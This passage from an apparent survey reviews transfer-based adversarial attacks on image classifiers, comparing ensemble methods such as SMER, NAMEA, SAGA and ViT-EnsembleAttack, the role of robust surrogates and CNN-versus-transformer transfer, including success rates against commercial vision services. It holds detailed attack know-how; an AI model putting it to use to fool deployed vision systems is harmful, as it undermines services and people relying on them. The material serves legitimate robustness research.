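Flatness on the surrogates does not control D, the useful part of the bound. Zheng and colleagues conclude that sharpness alone is not enough, and they criticize CWA and similar attacks for assuming that surrogates and targets come from the same population. Their example of a mismatch, a ResNet-50 surrogate and a ViT target, is close to the setting in which MI-CWA did worse than MI-FGSM.

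## What makes a set of surrogates diverse

An attacker who doesn't know which population the target comes from can try to cover several by choosing surrogates that differ. Papers on ensemble attacks call such a set diverse, but they variously mean differences in architecture, training, predictions or input gradients. A set can be diverse in one of these senses but not in another.

### Four kinds of difference

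*Architecture* is the easiest kind of diversity to state, usually as a count of design families. Three ResNets and a ViT, for example, count as two families. This count is a poor measure of how differently the models behave. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Chun and colleagues, 2022) measures similarity by how well attacks transfer between models. Because this measure is itself based on transfer, it can't be used to explain transfer.

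*Training* covers both the data and the recipe, and no single number captures both. For adversarial training, researchers report the budget used in training or the model's accuracy under a strong attack with full access to it. Milder changes to the recipe, such as image augmentation, also affect transfer. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), examples from a surrogate with standard training fooled VGG-16 in 71.4% of cases with a budget of 8/255. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, reduced this to 49.1% at a weak setting and 27.6% at a strong one. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, reduced it to 37.6% and 15.7%.

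The simplest measure of difference in *predictions* is the share of N images that two models label differently:

$$D(a,b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[f_a(x_i)\neq f_b(x_i)\right].$$

Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on at most 20% of natural images, so accurate models always look similar when compared on those images. This limit does not apply to adversarial images, and the diversity term in Yao and colleagues' theory concerns disagreement on adversarial images.

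The diversity of *input gradients* is usually measured by their average cosine similarity, with lower values meaning more diversity. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) uses this measure to choose object detectors as surrogates. The selection starts with the least similar pair, then adds the remaining candidate least similar to the detectors already chosen. However, a model can have a low cosine similarity to the others without being useful. A network with random weights would have a gradient nearly orthogonal to all the others, so this rule might well select it.

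Four linear classifiers show how the measures can give different results. Suppose that images have two pixels, which are always equal in natural images, and that each classifier labels an image "bright" when its score is positive.

| Scores of the two classifiers | Architecture | Labels on natural images | Cosine of the loss gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | Same | Always the same | 0 |
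| x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Same | Different when x₁ + x₂ is between 0 and 1 | 1 |

The first two classifiers agree on every natural image, but lowering only the first pixel from 0.1 to −0.1 fools one and does not affect the other. The second pair disagrees on many images, but perturbing the input in the same direction weakens both.

Something similar happens with real networks. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026; not the group behind the 2026 benchmark) tested an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on images that both classified correctly, so the two networks had the same architecture and made the same predictions on these images. With a budget of 4/255, each of seven attacks transferred from the ordinary network to the robust one in at most 2.2% of cases, and in the other direction in at most 6.4%.

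### The case for agreement and the case against it

SVRE, AdaEA and CWA are all designed to make the surrogates' contributions agree, because anything that only one surrogate contributes is probably specific to that surrogate and so won't help against an unseen target.

Tang et al. object that the disagreement between surrogates may also be what makes the attack transfer. If an ensemble contains three CNNs and one transformer, and the target is a transformer, a direction that comes only from the transformer surrogate could be the most useful one, and suppressing disagreement would remove it. They argue that this explains why SVRE and AdaEA lose much of their advantage when surrogates and targets come from different families, and they propose an attack, SMER, that uses each surrogate separately.

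Both arguments can be right, but for different targets. The shared part of the gradients is what transfers when the target is about equally related to every surrogate, while a single surrogate's own contribution matters more when the target closely resembles that surrogate.

### How SMER works

The name stands for stochastic mini-batch black-box attack with ensemble reweighing. A "mini-batch" here is a single surrogate. Like SVRE, SMER has an outer loop of ten steps and an inner loop with four times as many steps as there are surrogates, so sixteen for an ensemble of four. Each inner step works as follows:

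1. Take the next surrogate from a random sequence that includes every surrogate once in each round of four.
2. Multiply its logits by its current weight, compute the cross-entropy gradient at the inner image, divide the gradient by its L1 norm and add it to an inner momentum.
3. Compute the *reward* R, which is the cross-entropy loss of the whole weighted ensemble at that image.
4. Adjust the weights by one gradient step that lowers −ln R, with a learning rate of 0.02.
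5. Move the inner image by 1.6 in the direction of the sign of the inner momentum.

At the end of the loop, SMER normalises the inner momentum, adds it to the outer momentum and moves the outer image by one step. Each surrogate starts from the image the previous one left, so the perturbations are successive steps on one path rather than four independent attempts. Each outer step takes 16 image gradients, plus forward passes through all the surrogates for the reward. SVRE takes 36 gradients per outer step, and plain averaging takes 4.

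Tang et al. call the weight update reinforcement learning, but the reward is a differentiable loss and the update is ordinary gradient descent. Its direction is also surprising. With z for logits and q for the probabilities of the fused logits, the reward changes with the weight of surrogate i at the rate

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial w_i} = \sum_c q_c\, z_{i,c} - z_{i,y}.$$

With two classes, this equals −(1 − q_y) times the surrogate's margin. The weight therefore falls for a surrogate that still gives the right label and rises for one the attack has already fooled, which is the opposite of min-max weighting.

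This may do little harm, because the weights hardly affect the perturbation. In step 2, the weight multiplies the logits of one surrogate, and dividing the gradient by its L1 norm then cancels the change in its length, so the weight can't give one surrogate more influence than another. The weight doesn't affect the gradient's direction when there are two classes, and with a thousand it only changes how much the attack favors each wrong class over the others.

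### SMER's results

Tang et al. used ImageNet-compatible images and a budget of 16/255. The table shows average untargeted success with MI-FGSM as the base attack. The four CNN surrogates are the ones used in the SVRE experiments, and the mixed ensemble is ResNet-18, Inception v3, ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny.

| Surrogates | Held-out targets | Plain averaging | SVRE | AdaEA | SMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
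| Four CNNs | Three CNNs with ensemble adversarial training | 44.0% | 54.2% | 37.0% | 62.1% |
| Four CNNs | Six defences that transform the input | 55.6% | 65.4% | 64.0% | 81.6% |
| Four CNNs | Three robust transformers | 52.9% | 60.4% | 52.0% | 64.6% |
| Two CNNs, two transformers | Five CNNs | 81.8% | 85.4% | 82.4% | 90.8% |
| Two CNNs, two transformers | Six transformers | 78.5% | 74.8% | 82.4% | 88.4% |

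SMER leads by 4 to 16 points. In the first row, the averages for plain averaging and SVRE match those Xiong and colleagues published, and they also match for two other base attacks. These baselines may therefore come from the earlier paper, in which case implementation differences could explain part of the gap.

The results are better evidence for SMER than for the reasoning behind it. On the six transformers, SVRE did worse than plain averaging when the base attack was I-FGSM or MI-FGSM, as Tang et al. would predict, but better when it was TIM or TI-DIM. AdaEA, which also suppresses disagreement, beat plain averaging on those transformers with all four base attacks.

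The targeted test raises the same problem. With TI-DIM, SMER made the adversarially trained CNNs predict the target class in 27.3% of cases, against 5.1% for SVRE, 2.6% for AdaEA and 2.3% for plain averaging. Tang et al. conclude that reducing diversity is incompatible with targeted attacks. But plain averaging, which doesn't try to reduce diversity, did worst, and SVRE, which does, succeeded about twice as often.

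In the ablations, a random order of surrogates beat a fixed order by about five points. Adding the weights to a plain ensemble on logits raised success, and adding the single-surrogate steps raised it further. In a plain ensemble the weights do determine each surrogate's share, so a gain there is plausible. The paper doesn't test the single-surrogate steps without the weights, so the ablations don't show whether SMER needs the weights.

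### Two descriptions of one loop

SMER's inner loop resembles the cosine similarity encourager in CWA. Both go through the surrogates one at a time, normalise each gradient, add it to an inner momentum and discard the inner image afterwards. CWA makes one pass in a fixed order after a backward step, while SMER makes four passes in random order and moves by the sign. Chen and colleagues' derivation assumes small steps in random order, and SMER meets at least the condition about order. Tang et al. present SMER as a way to preserve diversity, while Chen and colleagues present their nearly identical procedure as a way to encourage agreement. Tang et al. didn't include CWA in their comparison.

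This is partly because the two sides measure different things. AdaEA and CWA compare the surrogates' gradients with each other, and SVRE deals with their spread around the mean. Tang et al. compare the attack's own step with the surrogates' mean gradient at the same iteration, and define the *discrepancy* as the reciprocal of the cosine between them. If four surrogates have orthogonal gradients of equal length, a step along just one of those gradients has a discrepancy of 2.

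This measure can be high even when the surrogates are all alike. If SMER attacked four copies of one network, its inner loop would still collect gradients at sixteen successive images, and their sum would differ from the gradient at the starting image wherever the loss surface is curved. In Tang et al.'s test, the discrepancy for SMER fell at first and then rose sharply. For SVRE and AdaEA it rose throughout, although both methods are meant to reduce disagreement.

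An attack can therefore aim for both diverse surrogates and agreement among them at the final image. When four dissimilar models agree on a direction, that is better evidence that it will work on other models than agreement among four similar ones. Wang and colleagues favor diversity in their benchmark, attributing the weak results of ensembles derived from a single model largely to limited diversity among the members. The remaining dispute is about how to process the gradients of a given set, and the missing test of SVRE's loop without its correction would provide direct evidence on that question.

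### Adversarially trained surrogates

Adding an adversarially trained model to a set of normally trained ones makes the set more diverse in training, and possibly in gradients, even if it adds no new architecture. Researchers disagree about whether such a model is a good surrogate.

The early evidence favoured a little robustness. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that slightly robust surrogates improved transfer, dramatically so for targeted attacks. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, then tested ResNet-50 surrogates trained to resist perturbations of different Euclidean lengths, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They ran targeted attacks for 300 steps on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 16/255. These are the success rates with their best loss function:

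| Length resisted in training | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Success on CNNs peaked at a surrogate robustness of about 0.1 and then fell. Springer and colleagues suggest that more robust networks rely less on the non-robust features that ordinary targets depend on. Against adversarially trained targets, success kept rising with the surrogate's robustness.

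Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, make a broader claim, that adversarially trained models produce more transferable examples in general. They trained 36 ImageNet architectures with a budget of 2/255. For the transfer test they used four small surrogates and eight larger targets, each in an ordinary and a robust version, and ran an untargeted attack with a budget of 16/255. They report the accuracy that the targets kept:

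| Surrogates | Ordinary targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Robust | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Using a robust surrogate instead of an ordinary one makes a very large difference against robust targets. Against ordinary targets, it lowers accuracy by only 6 more points, and architecture matters more. The ordinary EfficientNet-B0 left ordinary targets with 22.8% accuracy on average, lower than three of the four robust surrogates did. In the DenseNet, EfficientNet and ViT families, though not in MobileNet, an ordinary surrogate also did better than its robust version against a larger ordinary model. DenseNet-201, for example, kept 8.5% accuracy against examples from an ordinary DenseNet-121 and 12.0% against those from a robust one. Robust surrogates lowered the accuracy of both kinds of target by about 51 points. Awad and colleagues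 find it notable that these surrogates hurt robust targets most, but those targets were less accurate to begin with.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) reports a different result for ordinary targets. The study ran nine attacks on 181 models, with defended surrogates from RobustBench, a public ranking of models built to resist attack. Defended surrogates were more effective than ordinary ones only against defended targets. On ImageNet, ordinary surrogates lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by 33.2 points on average, and the best of three defended surrogates lowered it by 8.2. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 71.4 and 22.2.

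| Study | Dataset | Surrogate's training budget | Attack budget | Ordinary targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | ImageNet | 2/255 | 16/255 | Robust surrogates better by 6 points | Robust surrogates better by 35 points |
| Fenaux and colleagues | ImageNet | Usually 4/255 | 4/255 | Ordinary surrogates better by at least 25 points | Defended surrogates better by 2 to 3 points |
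| Fenaux and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Usually 8/255 | 8/255 | Ordinary surrogates better by at least 49 points | Defended surrogates better by 5 to 6 points |

The difference in attack budgets probably explains much of the conflict. Awad and colleagues used eight times the budget their surrogates were trained to resist, so they could easily fool the surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues generally used the same budget the defences were built for, and at that strength the attack often fails on the surrogate itself. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' tests, a standard attack with full access to a robust ResNet-50 succeeded in 32.2% of cases with a budget of 4/255 and in 88.2% with 16/255.

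The results for *LGV*, one of the nine attacks, support this reading. *LGV* first trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by 89.5 points even when it started from the most robust surrogate, while no other attack lowered it by more than 27 points from that surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training removes the surrogate's robustness.

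They also asked whether more robust defended models make better surrogates. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under a strong attack with full access to the model, drew one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each to attack the other defended models. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and its success lay between −0.5 and 0.5.

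With ten surrogates, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, so a moderate relationship could easily have been missed. A correlation coefficient would also miss a rise followed by a fall, which is the pattern Springer and colleagues found. Their best surrogate for CNNs was far less robust than any model in such a ranking. Changing every pixel value by 2/255, the budget of Awad and colleagues, gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 3 on an ImageNet picture. That is thirty times Springer and colleagues' optimum of 0.1, though the conversion is rough because the two kinds of training aren't equivalent. Slightly robust models may therefore still be better surrogates than ordinary ones, even if robustness and transfer are uncorrelated among robust models.

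### Shared sensitive pixels

Robust surrogates work much better against robust targets, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues looked for the reason in the input gradients. They marked each pixel value +1 or −1 according to the sign of its gradient, or 0 if the gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁵ in magnitude, and computed the cosine similarity between the resulting maps. The similarity was near zero between two ordinary classifiers and between an ordinary and a robust one. It was consistently positive between robust classifiers, even across architectures, and their sensitive pixels lay mostly on the object in the picture.

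Because the threshold is fixed, the maps depend on the scale of the loss. Multiplying a model's loss by ten would mark more of its pixels as sensitive without changing the gradient's direction. The transfer results are still consistent with the maps. The researchers divided each success rate by the same attack's success rate with full access to the target, to account for targets that are hard to fool even then. With a budget of 4/255, this ratio was 10 to 32% for attacks from one robust classifier to another, and about 1% for attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 to its robust counterpart.

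They found the same pattern in systems that answer questions about images. Attacks on an ordinary image encoder almost never transferred to three robust encoders, while attacks on the robust encoders succeeded against one another in 6 to 12% of cases, compared with 13 to 14% with full access to the target. Attacks between two of the robust encoders came close to the full-access rate, while attacks to or from the third reached about half of it. All these encoders have the same architecture, so how well attacks transferred between them depended on how similarly they were trained.

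Two robust surrogates are therefore less diverse in their gradients than two ordinary ones, yet they are the better pair if the target is robust. A rule that always picks the least similar models would tend to leave one of them out. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) proposes a rule that avoids this, by requiring at least one surrogate similar to the target and at least one dissimilar to it. It measures similarity by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares what two networks compute internally for the same images. If the rows of X and Y hold the two networks' activations for each image, with the mean of every column subtracted, the linear version is

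$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}.$$

The measure equals 1 if the activations differ only by rotation and overall scale. Developers testing their own model before release can compute it, but an attacker without access to the target's activations can't and has to guess whether the target is robust. Mixing robust and ordinary surrogates would hedge against a wrong guess. Springer and colleagues expected slightly robust models to improve ensemble attacks but didn't test this, and the later studies of robust surrogates didn't test mixing them with ordinary ones. The closest evidence is CWA's main experiment, in which plain averaging gained little from the two robust surrogates.

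## Mixing convolutional networks and vision transformers

An attacker has to guess the target's architecture family as well as its robustness. Perturbations crafted on CNNs often fail against vision transformers, so many recent attacks use surrogates from both families. Mixing them could help because the surrogates differ from each other, or only because one of them is from the same family as the target.

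### Measuring transfer between the families

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, 2021) measured transfer between seven ImageNet models (three ViTs, two ResNets and two Big Transfer (BiT) models). BiT models are ResNets pretrained, like the ViTs, on a much larger image collection. For each pair, they took 1,000 images that both models classified correctly and attacked one model with FGSM, MI-FGSM and PGD, an iterative attack similar to I-FGSM, using a budget of about 16/255. They recorded the highest of the three success rates on the other model. The table averages these rates by type of model.

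| Surrogate | ViT targets | BiT targets | ResNet targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 59% | 33% | 37% |
| BiT | 10% | 26% | 18% |
| ResNet | 24% | 40% | 88% |

Perturbations made on one ResNet nearly always fooled the other but fooled the ViTs only about a quarter of the time. Perturbations transferred better from ViTs to ResNets than the other way around.

Model family explains only part of this pattern. BiT models and ResNets are both CNNs, but perturbations from BiT models fooled ResNets half as often as perturbations from ViTs did. Input size also mattered. Perturbations from ViT-L-16 fooled ViT-B-16 90.9% of the time when both models used images 224 pixels wide. Those from a version of ViT-L-16 for images 512 pixels wide fooled ViT-B-16 only 28.0% of the time, about as often as they fooled ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, perturbations from ViT-L-16 fooled a BiT model 42.5% of the time and a ResNet-56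 13.0% of the time, perhaps because the ViT and the BiT model had similar early training. The study didn't vary family while holding training and input size fixed.

### The Self-Attention Gradient Attack

Low transfer suggests a defence: keep one ViT and one BiT model, and choose between them at random for each image. If an attack always fools the ViT but transfers to the BiT model in 26.3% of cases, it succeeds against this defence 63% of the time. Mahmood and colleagues built the Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA) to show that an attacker with full access to both models can do better:

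$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(G), \qquad G = \sum_{k\in \text{CNNs}} w_k \nabla_x J_k + \sum_{v\in \text{ViTs}} w_v\,\phi_v\otimes\nabla_x J_v .$$

The attacker sets the weights w by hand. The map φ_v estimates how much the ViT relies on each part of the image:

$$\phi_v = \left(\prod_{l}\Big[\tfrac1H\sum_{i=1}^{H}\big(\tfrac12 W_{l,i}+\tfrac12 I\big)\Big]\right)\otimes x .$$

W_{l,i} is the attention matrix of head i in layer l, and each entry gives the share that one patch contributes to another. The identity matrix I represents the connections that carry each patch's data past the attention layer unchanged. Multiplying the averaged matrices of all layers estimates how much the model relies on each original patch.

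φ_v is never negative, so it can't flip the sign of a ViT's gradient at any pixel. With a single ViT, it would therefore have no effect except where it is zero, as it is wherever the pixel value is zero. When the ViT's gradient is blended with a CNN's, φ_v determines where the ViT's gradient outweighs the CNN's.

SAGA succeeded in 91.8% of cases on ImageNet, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 74.0% on CIFAR-10. It beat a simple sum of the gradients, but that baseline lacked both the weights and the attention maps, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. SAGA had access to every model it attacked, so its success rates don't measure transfer to an unseen target.

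The random defence did better against a black-box attacker. On CIFAR-10, it kept 57% accuracy against an attack that trained a ViT surrogate on the defence's outputs. The attack used only that surrogate, not a mixed ensemble.

### Why perturbations cross poorly

One explanation starts with the input layer. A CNN's filters overlap, so each pixel affects several neighbouring outputs. A standard ViT's patches don't overlap, and it multiplies the 768 colour values of each 16-by-16-pixel patch by the same matrix E to produce a *token*, the list of numbers that later layers process. By the chain rule, the gradient within patch j is

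$$\nabla_{u_j} J = E^{\top}\,\nabla_{t_j} J,$$

where u_j holds the patch's values and t_j is its token. ViT-T, a small ViT common in these experiments, has tokens of 192 numbers. Its gradient in every patch is thus a combination of the same 192 patterns, a restriction that a CNN's gradient doesn't share.

Hwang and colleagues found some evidence that the input layer matters for transfer. They attacked 69 ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy, described each by 13 design components, and fitted a model that predicts how well attacks transfer between two classifiers based on which components differ. The basic architecture (CNN, transformer or a network that mixes patches with fully connected layers) had the most influence. The input layer mattered about as much as the activation function or the presence of attention.

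Grouping the models by how well adversarial examples transferred between them did not reproduce the model families exactly. One group contained several ViTs with 16-pixel patches and two networks that use such patches but no self-attention. Another contained Swin-T, a transformer with 4-pixel patches, and ConvNeXt-T, a CNN with the same kind of input layer. A ViT with 32-pixel patches fell into a group of mostly CNNs. Global attention alone therefore doesn't explain the divide. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, too, plain averaging over four CNNs fooled Swin about twice as often as it fooled ViT. But models with different patch sizes tend to differ in other design components as well, so neither result isolates the effect of patches.

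Another explanation concerns spatial frequency. A gradual change of brightness across an image has a low frequency, while a fine checkerboard has a high one. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) made adversarial examples with full access to each model, removed all frequencies above a cutoff, and measured accuracy as they raised the cutoff. With only low frequencies, CNNs were as accurate on adversarial images as on clean ones. As the cutoff rose, CNN accuracy on adversarial CIFAR-10 images increased to about 40% and then fell to zero. Transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones at low frequencies.

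If a perturbation made on a CNN works mainly through middle and high frequencies, it may miss the low frequencies to which a transformer is sensitive. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) is consistent with this. It describes attacks that change an image's frequency components directly, and reports that transformers are particularly vulnerable to low-frequency phase changes, which shift patterns within the image. It also suggests that ordinary gradient attacks favour high frequencies and so make transformers look more robust than they are.

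The filtering tests used small images and attacked each model directly, so they are evidence that the two families differ in sensitivity, but not that this difference affects transfer. Researchers could test this by filtering perturbations made on one family and measuring how often each frequency band fools models from the other.

### NAMEA

A third explanation is that CNNs and ViTs rely on different parts of the image. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) identified the regions that ResNet-18 relied on in 1,000 ImageNet images and replaced them with noise. As they replaced larger regions, accuracy fell by up to 30% on CNNs but by less than 10% on ViTs. They inferred that regions that matter little to a CNN may be important to a ViT, and vice versa.

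Their attack, NAMEA, therefore adds gradients from the regions that each surrogate does not attend to. "Attention" here doesn't mean a transformer's self-attention. It means a heat map from Grad-CAM, a method that works on both families. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps A_c of one late layer, weights each by its average effect on the logit of the true class, and keeps the positive part of their sum:

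$$a_c = \frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial A_c[i,j]}, \qquad H = \max\Big(0,\;\sum_c a_c A_c\Big),$$

where Z is a normalising constant. NAMEA enlarges H to the size of the image and marks every pixel where it reaches at least 0.6 as attended.

Each outer step starts with two copies of the current adversarial image, a training copy and a testing copy. With four surrogates, the inner loop then repeats the following 16 times:

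1. Take the next surrogate, in the same kind of random order as SMER.
2. Compute its gradient on the training copy, and move that copy one step along the gradient's sign.
3. Find the region the surrogate attends to, giving a mask M that is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere.
4. Fill that region of the testing copy with random noise, compute the surrogate's gradient there, and move the testing copy one step.

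For the testing copy, NAMEA also rescales the gradients inside the surrogates. It amplifies those in a CNN's middle layers and reduces the weakest channels in a transformer. After the loop, it combines the last gradient from each copy:

$$g = g^{\text{train}} + g^{\text{test}}\otimes(1-M).$$

Inside the attended region, the update thus depends only on the training gradient. Elsewhere it depends on both.

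The published equations replace both gradients at every inner step, although the method's name and description suggest that it sums CNN and ViT gradients. If the code does the same, each outer update uses gradients from only the last surrogate in the sequence. The other surrogates then influence the update only by moving the two copies, and the attack combines CNNs and ViTs over successive steps. SMER instead adds all its inner gradients to a running sum.

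### NAMEA's results

The four surrogates were ViT-T, DeiT-T, ResNet-18 and Inception v3, the same mixture AdaEA used with its adaptive weights. The perturbation budget was 8/255, with ten outer steps. The table lists average attack success with MI-FGSM alone and with DIM's random resizing added.

| Attack | 9 transformers | 8 CNNs | 6 hybrids | 9 transformers, with DIM | 8 CNNs, with DIM | 6 hybrids, with DIM |
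|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 39.3% | 46.3% | 34.3% | 50.0% | 63.5% | 48.8% |
| SVRE | 37.1% | 51.5% | 35.2% | 55.8% | 70.4% | 55.2% |
| CWA | 40.3% | 44.3% | 28.5% | 61.4% | 70.3% | 55.6% |
| SMER | 48.4% | 54.3% | 38.7% | 72.1% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| NAMEA | 58.7% | 63.2% | 48.3% | 77.5% | 83.7% | 74.8% |

NAMEA led SMER by 9 to 10 points with MI-FGSM and by 5 to 7 with DIM. It took 0.91 seconds per image, compared with 0.70 for SMER and 0.03 for plain averaging. Extra computation could therefore explain part of its lead over plain averaging, but much less of its lead over SMER.

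The ablations support using both copies. Average attack success fell by 9.2 points without the testing copy, by 7.4 without the training copy and by about 2 without the internal rescaling. To check whether any second copy would work as well, Zou and colleagues replaced the masking with random shuffling and rotation of image blocks, and also added copies made this way to SMER. NAMEA with its original masking did better than both variants.

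It is less clear that the ignored regions are responsible. Using attended regions or random patches for the testing copy gave lower success, but those versions also dropped the mask from the final sum, which in a separate test lowered success by about 2.7 points. Success also hardly changed when the two copies used surrogates from different families at each step instead of the same surrogate. This doesn't contradict the hypothesis, since every surrogate is still used, but it is no evidence that pairing a CNN with a ViT matters.

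With six surrogates, the researchers added BiT-101 and Swin-T, and with eight, also DenseNet-121 and ConViT-B. These are average success rates over the 17 transformers and CNNs, with DIM:

| Surrogates | Plain averaging | SMER | NAMEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56.4% | 75.1% | 80.4% |
| 6 | 66.4% | 85.3% | 90.4% |
| 8 | 72.0% | 90.1% | 95.2% |

NAMEA kept a lead of about five points over SMER. The rise with ensemble size is harder to interpret, because the new surrogates were closely related to several targets (BiT-50, Swin-B and two larger DenseNets). The surrogate ConViT-B was also one of the 17 targets. Removing it from the targets would lower the eight-surrogate average by at most 0.3 points for NAMEA and at most 1.8 for plain averaging.

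### An ensemble made only of transformers

In *ViT-EnsembleAttack*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead used only transformers as surrogates (ViT-B/16, PiT-B, DeiT-B and Visformer-S) and added randomness inside each one to make them more varied. However, Visformer also contains convolutions.

Each surrogate has three modified versions: one drops attention heads at random, one multiplies the attention scores by random factors, and one mixes the features inside the fully connected blocks with a shuffled copy of themselves. A search tries 50 settings for each version and keeps the setting whose perturbations best fool the other three original surrogates. The search runs only once, before the attack, on 4,000 images separate from those in the test.

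The attack then uses all twelve modified models, with two random passes through each, so every step costs six times as much as plain averaging. It weights each surrogate by its loss L_i:

$$w_i = \frac{L_i^{-b}}{\sum_j L_j^{-b}}, \qquad b=2 .$$

With b = 1, this would be the loss balancing from the work on object detectors. With b = 2, a surrogate with half the loss of another gets four times the weight. In an untargeted attack, this weighting favours surrogates that the perturbation has not yet fooled, as min-max weighting does. The attack also takes steps three times the usual size.

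The budget was 16 on the 0–255 scale. The ablation averages success over four base attacks, with eight transformers in one group of targets and seven CNNs plus one hybrid in the other:

| Version | Transformers | CNNs and hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 70.5% | 48.1% |
| Larger steps only | 87.1% | 65.5% |
| Modified models only | 93.4% | 78.8% |
| Modified models and weights | 95.7% | 81.0% |
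| All three | 98.4% | 88.3% |

Modifying the models was the most effective change, and it helped more on the CNNs than on the transformers. An ensemble can therefore improve against the other family without including a model from it. But larger steps alone added 17.4 points on the CNNs without extra computation, and the competing attacks used steps of the usual size. Cao and colleagues report a lead of 15.3 points over SMER on the second group of targets, which would have been about 8 points with the usual step size.

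The results don't show whether an all-transformer ensemble is better than a mixed one, because Cao and colleagues used twice NAMEA's budget and mostly larger surrogates. They also didn't apply their modifications to an ensemble that included CNNs.

### The same number of models, a different mix

Zou and colleagues' comparison is more useful because it varies the mix of CNNs and transformers while keeping the number of surrogates fixed. The table gives NAMEA's results with I-FGSM and three surrogates. The all-CNN ensemble apparently consists of ResNet-18, Inception v3 and BiT-101, and the all-transformer ensemble of ViT-T, DeiT-T and Swin-T.

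| Surrogates | 9 transformers | 8 CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Three CNNs | 13.4% | 41.8% |
| Two CNNs, one transformer | 28.4% | 43.3% |
| One CNN, two transformers | 37.9% | 41.8% |
| Three transformers | 41.1% | 26.6% |

Including a model from the target's family in the ensemble made the largest difference. Replacing one of three CNNs with a transformer raised success on transformers by 15.0 points, and replacing one of three transformers with a CNN raised success on CNNs by 15.2 points. The all-transformer ensemble fooled CNNs twice as often as the all-CNN ensemble fooled transformers, although the two did about equally well against their own families. Mahmood and colleagues' tests showed the same asymmetry.

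If only family membership mattered, replacing a CNN surrogate with a vision transformer should reduce success on CNN targets. But replacing BiT-101 with DeiT-T raised success on those targets by 1.5 points, and by 2.3 to 5.4 points on the four DenseNet and VGG targets, which are not close relatives of BiT-101. This looks like a separate benefit from diversity, but BiT-101 may just be a poor surrogate. In the 2021 measurements, perturbations from BiT models transferred badly even to ordinary ResNets.

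Using one CNN among the three surrogates instead of none lowered success on transformer targets by 3.2 points. The whole loss came from Swin-B, a larger relative of Swin-T. On the other eight transformers, NAMEA averaged 40.5% with ResNet-18 as the third surrogate and 40.0% with Swin-T. SMER and AdaEA still did better on those eight targets with Swin-T, by 2.7 and 6.2 points. So when the surrogates already include models from the target's family, adding one from the other family sometimes works as well as adding another from the same family, but there is little sign that it works better.

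Swin-B also affects the paper's advice on the best mix. Among the ensembles of four models it tested, one CNN and three transformers did best. But replacing Inception v3 with Swin-T to make that mix raised success on Swin-B from 21.8% to 56.1%. On the other 16 targets, two CNNs and two transformers averaged 50.4%, and one CNN and three transformers averaged 50.0%.

These comparisons used one set of models for each mix and a single base attack, so different models could change the smaller gaps. The gain from including a surrogate from the target's family is much larger, and it appears for both convolutional and transformer targets. For an attacker who doesn't know the target's family, the evidence supports using at least one surrogate from each family, while the exact ratio seems less important.

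### Hybrids and newer targets

Hybrid networks combine convolutions with attention, so they are a useful test for a mixed ensemble. In NAMEA's experiments, hybrids were harder to fool than either convolutional networks or transformers for every attack in the results table. Including both families among the surrogates therefore doesn't guarantee good transfer to a network that combines them. The fixed-size comparison didn't include these hybrids, so it is unknown whether a mixed ensemble transfers to them better than a single-family one. The groups also overlap, since the nine models counted as transformers include Visformer and LeViT, which both use convolutions.

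ViT-EnsembleAttack's results on its hybrid target, MobileViTv2, are probably misprinted. In all 20 rows, the success rate for MobileViTv2 equals the average of the seven CNN columns to one decimal place. If the overall averages elsewhere in the paper are based on the correct figures, ViT-EnsembleAttack and SMER both have a success rate of about 86% on MobileViTv2, so ViT-EnsembleAttack has no clear advantage there.

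Zou and colleagues also tested the attacks on three commercial services of unknown design, counting an attack as successful if the true label was missing from the service's top five. With DIM, NAMEA succeeded on 55 of 100 images against Google, 53 against Alibaba and 64 against Baidu. SMER succeeded on 52, 48 and 61, but the differences are too small to establish that NAMEA is better on any one service.

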